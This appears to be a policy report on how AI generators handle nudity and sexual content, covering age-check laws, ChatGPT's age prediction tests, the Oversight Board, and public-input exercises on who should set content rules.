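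ChatGPT's age prediction did not move any of the test accounts to the teen version. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days as young teenagers. They discussed puberty, school lockers and homework, and eventually said they were 13, which ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies. Seven days may be too short for a system that looks for patterns over time, and the group ran all its tests from the San Francisco area. Still, a plain statement of age is about the clearest signal a user can give. A teenager who registers with a false age may not get the protections she would have received by giving her real one.

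The group didn't test image generation, so its results don't show whether a teenager could get a painted nude or a breast diagram. Other providers have done worse at identifying minors. Common Sense Media (2026) had already criticized Grok in January for doing this poorly and for often producing sexual material.

### Which laws require a check

Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography. The duty has applied since January 2025 to services that publish their own pornography and since July 2025 to those that allow users to share it. Ofcom accepts ID checks, facial age estimation and credit cards, among other methods, but not a typed date of birth. The Act also covers AI generators, and in November 2025 Ofcom fined the nudifier company Itai Tech £50,000 for having no age checks. But the pornography rules exempt material that is only text, so they would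 not have required a check for OpenAI's text-only adult mode.

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a challenge to a Texas law that requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The pornography industry's trade association argued that the law burdened adults who have a right to see the material. In 2004, the Court had kept the Child Online Protection Act blocked, partly because filters installed by parents seemed a less restrictive way to protect children.

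This time the Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that states may keep such material from children and require proof of age to do so, and that adults have no right to avoid proving their age. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally and so had to pass a milder test than the one the Court used in 2004. Justice Kagan, dissenting, agreed that protecting children was a compelling goal but thought Texas should have to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. She pointed out that having to identify themselves to a pornography site may deter adults. Thomas's comparison with showing ID in a shop is weaker online because a website, unlike a shop assistant who glances at a card, may keep a copy.

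More than twenty other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling. Most copy the one-third rule, which suits a site with a fixed stock of videos but is hard to apply to a generator, whose pictures don't exist until someone requests them. Explicit material would almost certainly make up less than a third of ChatGPT's output, however it was counted, while a site that sells only explicit pictures would exceed the threshold. Wyoming and South Dakota have no such threshold, so their laws could apply to a general tool with an explicit mode.

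| Law or guidance | What it covers | Does it reach generators? |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, Britain | Pornography, but not text alone | Yes, if the tool can produce pornographic pictures, video or audio |
| Texas law and most of its copies | Sites where over a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors | Specialized sites probably, general chatbots probably not |
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots whose operator knows the user is a minor | Yes, but it doesn't order an age check |
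| Industry codes, Australia | Sexually explicit and other age-restricted material | Yes, including AI companion chatbots |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Pornography on platforms that spread users' posts | Only if the generator is part of such a platform |

California's law bars companion chatbots from showing sexually explicit pictures to users the operator knows are minors. It is unclear whether a company legally knows that a user is 13 when its chatbot's reply acknowledges that age, as happened in the Common Sense Media test. A company that never checks ages may be able to argue that it didn't know.

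Australia's codes have applied to chatbots since March 2026, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The European guidelines, which aren't binding in themselves, recommend age verification rather than age estimation for pornography. The European Commission has also designed an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. This would prevent much of the loss of privacy if the app works as designed and people without ID have another way to use it.

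### Where people go instead

After age checks began in Britain in July 2025, the number of daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom's estimates. Some may have been adults protecting their privacy, and the figures don't show how many were children.

Others moved to sites that ignored the law. The Washington Post examined 90 of the most-visited pornography sites in Britain that August and found 14 without age checks. All 14 had gained British visitors, and one had doubled its traffic in a year.

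The best evidence from the United States is a study by David Lang and colleagues (2025), which compared Google searches in states that had passed age-check laws with searches in similar states that had not. Searches for Pornhub, which had blocked many of these states, fell by 51%. Searches for a large competitor that hadn't complied rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits and can't separate adults from minors, but it suggests that many people found another site instead of giving up.

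Age checks can still protect a child who would otherwise come across pornography by accident, since she isn't looking for a way around them. They do less to stop a determined 16-year-old, and they may lead him to sites with worse material.

A VPN gets users around an age check if the provider checks only where the law requires it, but it is less useful if the provider ties the check to the account and applies it in every country. A greater concern is that someone who refuses to show ID can run an open model at home or visit a nudifier site instead.

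### What knowing a user's age settles

One of the best reasons for a cautious default is that the user may be a child, and children can't give the informed consent that Feinberg and the defenders of user choice rely on. A reliable age check removes that reason for everyone who passes, so a provider that still refuses a painted nude to a verified adult needs a different reason.

Even a perfect check would not have saved OpenAI's adult mode, though, because only the objection about minors depended on age.

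A provider can use an age check to establish who is eligible to choose adult content, but not what they find decent. A 45-year-old in Jakarta may want the beach picture, dislike it or be indifferent, so the user still has to make the choice, and Indonesian law may forbid the picture in any case. The check also creates another record that could endanger users such as the woman in Kazan.

Countries also disagree about who counts as a child and what a child shouldn't see. South Korea's youth protection law covers people until the year they turn 19. France admitted 12-year-olds to the film *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Britain required viewers to be 18, the United States let children in with a parent, and Malaysia banned it for everyone. A provider that sets a single age limit of 18 still has to decide which content to restrict to adults, the same problem it had with its default content rule.

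### The five requests with an age check

Checking age makes the most difference for the photorealistic image of a topless woman. A provider could show it to verified adults where the law allows and show everyone else a version in which she wears a swimsuit. This would seem overcautious in Nice, where children see topless women on the beach, but the Texas law lists the female nipple among the things that can make material harmful to minors.

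There is less reason to restrict oil paintings of reclining nudes, since museums show them to school groups. British law defines pornography as material made mainly for sexual arousal, which an ordinary painted nude is not. A 16-year-old studying Titian should be able to generate one.

AI tools should show breast self-examination diagrams without checking the user's age. A teenage girl worried about a lump may have no ID, and she may not want to explain to a parent why she needs ID.

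A user's age does not help decide whether an AI tool should produce the portrait of the Prophet or uncover a veiled woman's hair in a photograph. The religious objection to the portrait is the same whether the user is 16 or 60. In the woman's case, the user's age does not show whether she consented, and an adult can misuse her photograph as easily as a teenager can.

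## Who has the right to decide

A provider that checks ages still has to decide what to keep from children, and one that offers content levels has to decide what each level contains. Whoever makes these decisions makes them for people in many countries, many of whom will dislike the result.

In this report, a decision-maker is legitimate if people who disagree with its decisions still have some reason to obey them, whether or not the decisions are right. When a referee wrongly disallows a goal, both teams still have reason to obey him because they accepted him as referee before the match. They have no such reason to obey a spectator who had a better view. Similarly, a provider could have a sensible rule on nudity but no standing to impose it on people in Jakarta. A parliament could pass a foolish law that its citizens still have some reason to obey.

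### Companies

A provider can claim the freedom to choose what its AI tool offers, since it built the tool, pays to run it, and doesn't force anyone to use it. A bookshop can likewise decline to stock erotica. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a social network exercises freedom of expression when it chooses which posts to show. The case didn't concern AI tools, but their providers can make a similar argument. Providers also can't avoid choosing, since every tool needs some default.

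Users can't switch AI providers as easily as bookshops, because there are few large providers and most are American or Chinese. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because it won't write erotica can try Grok, but someone who wants a tool with an Indonesian idea of modesty may find nothing comparable. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe notes that social networks bind their users "on a take-it-or-leave-it basis" and calls on governments to correct this imbalance without pushing companies into removing too much content. Switching doesn't help a woman whose photograph a stranger has uploaded, since she may never have used the tool.

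A company can make its decisions more carefully without giving outsiders any power over them. Any employee of OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final text. This is better than leaving the decision to one executive, but OpenAI chose everyone in the group.

Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman responded to critics of ChatGPT's planned erotica, including the investor Mark Cuban, by saying that OpenAI was not the world's elected moral police. The critics could have replied that nobody elected OpenAI to permit erotica either. Altman's defenders could fairly answer that only a prohibition needs a mandate, because people who dislike erotica don't have to read it. That argument applies to stories about invented adults but not to pictures of real people.

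### Governments

An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company in several respects. Voters can remove it, courts can review its laws, and it is supposed to consider everyone in the country, including people who never use the tool. These are good reasons for a provider to put a country's law above its own preferences when it offers the tool there.

A government's mandate doesn't extend beyond its borders, though. Indonesian voters didn't elect a government to make rules for people in Nice. Some governments have no real mandate at home either, and even a democratic majority has doubtful authority over a picture it will never see, such as the birthday card in Kazan.

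Governments can nevertheless affect users abroad by working through a company's own rules. *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018), by the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, examines this practice. Platforms generally remove illegal material only in the country that asked, but they remove material worldwide if it breaks their terms of service. Officials increasingly make requests under those terms instead of going through the courts. An official who persuades a platform that a picture breaks its nudity rule can therefore get it removed worldwide, perhaps even if no local law prohibits it.

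If a ministry quietly persuaded an AI provider to tighten its default content rule, users everywhere would get the stricter tool and have no law to read or challenge. The provider's home government has the most influence, because it can regulate how the company trains its models as well as what it sells locally. This lets American and Chinese officials affect what people see in countries that have no say over them.

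### The human rights standard

Human rights law belongs to no single company or country, so it is a natural place to look for a common rule. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, including art, "regardless of frontiers". According to Kaye, 170 states had ratified the treaty by 2018.

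The third paragraph of Article 19 lets a state restrict this freedom, but only if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality:** a public law must define the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction must be likely to achieve its aim, and no less intrusive measure would do.

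The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply the tests. The Committee's independent experts monitor the treaty, and their comments are authoritative but not binding. According to the comment, religious or customary law cannot itself be the legal basis for a restriction, and a state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Limits that protect morals must rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition".

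The UN Human Rights Committee also refuses to give states a margin of appreciation, the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights gave England over *The Little Red Schoolbook*. It judges for itself whether a restriction was necessary. It is stricter still on blasphemy, and considers laws against disrespect for a religion incompatible with the treaty unless they meet the conditions for banning religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Pakistan ratified the treaty in 2010, and its law on defiling the Prophet's name plainly goes further than those conditions allow.

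The treaty binds states. Companies are covered by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are voluntary and were endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011. Under them, companies should avoid harming people's rights, study the effects of their products, consult the people likely to be harmed, and remedy the harm they cause. Where local law conflicts with human rights, a company should respect those rights as far as it can.

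Kaye proposed in 2018 that platforms write the Article 19 tests into their own terms of service, which he called "human rights by default". He thought national laws were unsuitable for a company that wants common rules for users in many cultures, and that appeals to the needs of a "community" left the company free to do what it liked. He also expected the approach to help companies when governments pressed them to censor, since a company that applies a treaty standard to itself is in a better position to hold a government to the same treaty.

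Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, pointed out that this would be a significant change for most companies, because they don't base their rules on any particular body of law. But Douek (2019), in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech*, described the idea as fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report and no longer so a year later. In 2021, Meta announced a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles.

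Kaye wrote mainly about services that host other people's posts, but he meant the framework to work for the whole technology sector. An AI provider applying it would have hardly any legitimate aim in refusing adults the reclining nude or the breast self-examination diagram. Refusing to unveil a woman in a photograph would protect her privacy, which is among the rights of others. Refusing the beach picture worldwide would probably fail the necessity test, because a content level or a request for confirmation would also spare people who don't want to see it. A ban on every respectful portrait of the Prophet would be hard to reconcile with the Committee's view of blasphemy laws.

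### Objections to the standard

Article 19 limits restrictions on expression, so it bears on refusals and fixed bans. It gives little guidance on what a tool should depict when the user leaves the details open. Someone who types "a woman at the seaside" and gets a woman in a swimsuit has not been denied anything she asked for. A provider could meet every Article 19 test and still have to decide what the woman wears.

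The standard is also vague about nudity. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) notes that international human rights bodies have not addressed the consequences of permitting or prohibiting consensual adult nudity. A provider therefore has general tests but no rulings that show how to apply them to, for example, an image of a topless woman on a beach.

The requirement that morals draw on more than one tradition can also give a widely shared dislike of nudity more standing than a sacred prohibition that matters far more to those who observe it. A ban on bare breasts might satisfy the requirement because it could appeal to Islamic, Christian, Hindu and secular ideas of decency. A ban on portraits of Muhammad probably would not, because it comes from one religion. The requirement still has a good purpose, which is to stop a dominant religion from imposing its morals on everyone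 else.

A more basic objection is that the standard is less universal than its supporters think. The textbook *International Human Rights* sets out the dispute. Cultural relativists hold that at least some rights and moral rules depend on cultural context. Defenders of universal rights reply that countries can put the same universal right into practice differently. For example, a fair trial doesn't require a jury. This reply is persuasive about trials but less helpful on modesty, where people disagree about whether a restriction is needed at all.

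The Committee used to defer more to governments. In 1982 it considered a complaint that Finland's state broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. It found no common standard of public morals and accepted that national authorities should have some discretion. *From 'Margin of Discretion' to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination* (2022) critically examines how the Committee's approach changed. The Committee has never fully explained why it now interprets public morals so much more strictly, and a government that dislikes the result can reasonably ask for an explanation.

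Many governments, including Indonesia's, chose to join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so calling it a Western imposition is too simple. But China has signed without ratifying, and Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have not joined. A provider that applied Article 19 in Saudi Arabia would be holding the country to a treaty it never accepted.

It is also unclear how far rules written for states suit companies. Yuval Shany, a legal scholar and former member of the Committee, points out that modern human rights law developed after 1945 to limit the power of governments. A government can imprison an artist for making a banned nude, but an artist refused by a company can usually use another tool. That difference justifies giving companies more freedom, though less of it when a few companies supply nearly everyone. A company that applies the tests to itself also judges whether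 its own restrictions are necessary.

### What the Oversight Board shows

Meta tried to answer that last objection by creating the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Meta funds it through a trust so that the company can't simply cut off its money after an unwelcome ruling. Five-member panels decide cases, and a majority of the whole Board must approve each decision.

The Board's two cases about a transgender and non-binary couple show that an outside body can uncover inconsistent moderation. After three users reported one of the couple's bare-chested photographs, Meta's moderators judged it acceptable. A fourth report went to another moderator, who removed it. Moderators approved the other photograph twice before one took it down. Repeated complaints can get a harmless post removed even if each reviewer is fairly reliable. If each reviewer wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts,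 four independent reviews would remove about 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴).

Meta had removed the photographs as sexual solicitation, apparently because they showed covered breasts and came with a link to a fundraising page. Its public rule required an offer of something sexual. Its internal guidance counted a link to a subscription site as an offer and covered breasts as a suggestive pose, so a moderator following the guidance could remove posts that the public rule allowed.

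The Oversight Board also applied the Article 19 tests to Meta's nudity rule and found it too confusing to pass the test of legality. The rule banned uncovered female nipples with a long list of exceptions, and moderators had to consider at least 18 further internal factors, including how much scarring was visible after surgery. Meta allowed an image of a nipple if the person identified as non-binary but prohibited the same image if the person identified as a woman. When in doubt, moderators were to treat the body as female and apply the stricter rule. *Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024) examines the case and argues that transgender bodies expose the assumptions about sex built into such policies.

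Meta told the Board that its nudity rule was consistent with public morals but not ultimately based on them, because "moral standards around nudity differ so widely across cultures". It justified the rule mainly as a way to protect minors and people who had not consented. The Board accepted most of Meta's aims but found the rule broader than they required. Warning screens, age limits and user controls could serve some of those aims with fewer removals. When users appealed nudity removals on Instagram between April and June 2022, Meta restored 21% of the posts.

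Board members agreed that the posts should stay up but disagreed about what rule should replace Meta's. Some wanted a nudity rule that made no distinction by sex. Others liked that in principle but doubted that Meta could then keep out non-consensual images. A third group thought human rights law permitted reasonable distinctions between men and women. The Board recommended "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" but did not specify them. Its members had the same facts and the same legal standard, so better information about the case would not have resolved their disagreement.

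The Board's power is narrow. Its ruling bound Meta on the two posts, which Meta had already restored. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it doesn't have to adopt them. When the decision came out in January 2023, Meta had chosen to comply fully with about 40 of more than 130 recommendations, according to Gizmodo.

Progress on nudity and local custom has been slow. In 2018 Kaye urged companies to consult indigenous groups about it. In early 2023 Meta removed a picture of a nude Jain saint that an Indian state legislator had posted from an event, then referred the case to its Oversight Board (Meta, 2023). For monks of one Jain sect, nakedness is a sign that they have given up all possessions, so the rule had treated a religious practice as indecency. In 2025 the Board asked Meta to publish an existing exception for some pictures of bare-chested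 indigenous women. People can't rely on the exception if they don't know about it. In June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed this request as "assessing feasibility".

An outside board could test an AI tool in ways it can't test a social network. It could submit the same hundred requests every month from accounts in several countries and publish which ones the tool refused, without waiting for a user to appeal. Kaye suggested an industry-wide council modelled on the press councils that hear complaints about newspapers, which would also keep each company from setting up its own judge.

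Reviewers would still need to know what people outside their own circles think. The Oversight Board received 130 public comments on the couple's posts, including 97 from the United States and Canada, one from the Middle East and North Africa, and one from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board acknowledged that comments may not represent world opinion.

### Asking the public

Companies have also recruited members of the public instead of waiting for comments. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that drew broad support, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. It later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules it used for Claude 3. All the participants were American, and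 the principles were too general to determine whether a tool should draw a nude.

Meta's community forums have been more international. Meta and Stanford University brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and about 1,500 from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss chatbots. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same questions before and after the discussions. This gave them a chance to consider objections, which an ordinary survey doesn't. Neither forum was about nudity, and Meta treated the results as advice.

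The exercise closest to the subject is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their ranking. A separate AI model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

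People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI took this as broad support for the Spec, but warned that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the rules. Agreement was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Many participants wanted a more permissive rule on sexual content than the Spec's. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, reports that a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but put off the change until it had done more research and built safeguards. Rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were also less likely to change, and the erotica rule was near the top. The adult mode that Altman announced that autumn would have loosened the rule, but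 OpenAI shelved it.

As OpenAI acknowledged, participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could favour erotica without weighing the dangers its advisers later raised, children's safety and emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that OpenAI ignored a clear public verdict. A forum like Meta's might have found less support for erotica, or only conditional support. Still, participants could only advise OpenAI, which had the power to stop the project.

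The survey had too few participants per country to show whether countries differed on sexual content. If a third of the 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each. Each participant saw at most 20 of roughly 1,000 prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 17 people per prompt, which leaves around 11 from outside the United States, fewer than one per country. The earlier survey of Facebook users in eight countries is better evidence on this question. In that survey, Egyptians ranked sexual content as considerably worse than Vietnamese people did.

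*CoVal*, OpenAI's January 2026 follow-up, uses written criteria from the same exercise, such as "adopt a neutral tone", which participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score new responses, then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries which responses they preferred. People chose the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The group's criteria therefore predicted individual preferences, but only modestly.

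The scoring method also affects whose views count. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one participant writes "never describe a naked body" and rates it 10, its weight is 10 because nobody else can rate it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average has a weight of 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the group's dominant views, and that results depend on the choice of whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

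### Whose opinion counts, and how much

Even a perfect survey would not settle how to weight the answers. For example, a tool's users in five countries might vote on what it should do when an adult asks for the beach picture. It could refuse, ask the user to confirm, or draw the picture at once.

| Country | Population | Users | Refuse | Confirm | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large country | 600 million | 30 million | 60% | 30% | 10% |
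| One rich country | 200 million | 120 million | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Three small countries, each | 40 million | 10 million | 20% | 60% | 20% |

If users think like everyone else in their country, each way of counting produces a different winner:

| Weighting | Refuse | Confirm | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | **44%** | 34% | 22% |
| Each country counts equally | 26% | **48%** | 26% |
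| Each user counts equally | 20% | 35% | **45%** |

Counting people treats everyone as equals, but it lets the preferences of hundreds of millions who never use the tool affect what others see in private. Sen's paradox depends on meddlesome preferences of this kind. Counting each country equally protects small cultures from large ones, but in this example it gives a citizen of the small country 15 times the influence of a citizen of the large one. Counting only users favours the people who have to live with the rule, but it also favours rich countries that adopted the tool early. It leaves out people who avoided the tool because it offended them, and women whose photographs other people upload.

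OpenAI's sample followed none of these principles. About a third of the participants came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI had conceded in February 2025 that its earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The weighting matters less if people can express a second choice. Suppose everyone who wants a refusal would prefer confirmation to drawing the picture at once, and everyone who wants it drawn at once would prefer confirmation to a refusal. Confirmation then beats refusal by 56% to 44% when each person counts equally, and beats immediate drawing by 55% to 45% when each user counts equally. It beats both alternatives under all three weightings. A provider could therefore look for a middle option before arguing about whose votes count most.

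Some questions have no workable middle option. A provider might offer to paint the Prophet Muhammad with a veiled face, as Ottoman artists did. That would satisfy some Muslims, but not anyone who objects to all depictions, or an art historian who needs a copy of the Tabriz painting. Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. A user who wants a beach picture may forget about it in a minute, while a believer may remember a portrait of the Prophet for years.

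### Dividing the decision

Different claimants could decide different questions, since most have a good claim to decide some of them but none has a good claim to decide them all.

| Question | Who would decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May a tool make a sexual or unveiled picture of a real person? | The person shown, with a ban everywhere unless she consents | It is her image, wherever the user lives |
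| Is this picture legal here? | The country's legislature and courts, within the limits of human rights law | They have authority over their own territory |
| What may a willing adult see in private, where it is lawful? | That adult | Other people's wishes about it are meddlesome |
| What does the tool draw when nobody has specified? | The provider, with public input and outside review | Someone has to choose, and the user can override it |

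The main argument for this division is that the harder a rule is to escape, the stronger the justification it needs. A default that anyone can change with one sentence needs little authority behind it, so a company can reasonably set it. Protecting a real person from abuse can justify a fixed worldwide ban, but a general dislike of nudity can't. By the same argument, filters on training data deserve more outside scrutiny than they get, because users can neither see nor reverse them.

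Someone still has to classify the questions, and the classification can decide the answer. A secular user in Lyon would call a portrait of the Prophet a matter of private taste. A devout user might call it a wrong against the Prophet, and a Pakistani court would call it a crime. A provider that treats it as taste sides with the user in Lyon. The provider could argue that only a living, identifiable person can withhold consent. That rule is workable and protects the veiled woman, but a believer has no reason to accept it as neutral. The most a provider can do is publish how it has classified such requests, give its reasons, and let an outside body criticize them.

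The categories can also conflict. An adult in Jakarta may want a picture that Indonesian law forbids, and the ban may go further than human rights law allows. Under this division, the provider must obey the law in most cases and judge for itself when a law is bad enough to resist. The provider therefore keeps some of the power that the division was supposed to take away.

Small providers can't afford panels in twenty countries or a board of their own. They would probably copy a large provider's rules, so that provider's choices would affect even more people. A shared council could spread the cost, though the largest companies would probably pay for most of it and expect some influence in return.

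A provider could also ask for public input and then ignore it. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey, recruited the participants and decided which proposals to adopt. The company would have found it harder to disregard the answers if it had announced beforehand which rules were open to change and promised to explain every rejection publicly. Meta must already respond to its Oversight Board within 60 days, and a provider could promise the same to the people it surveys.
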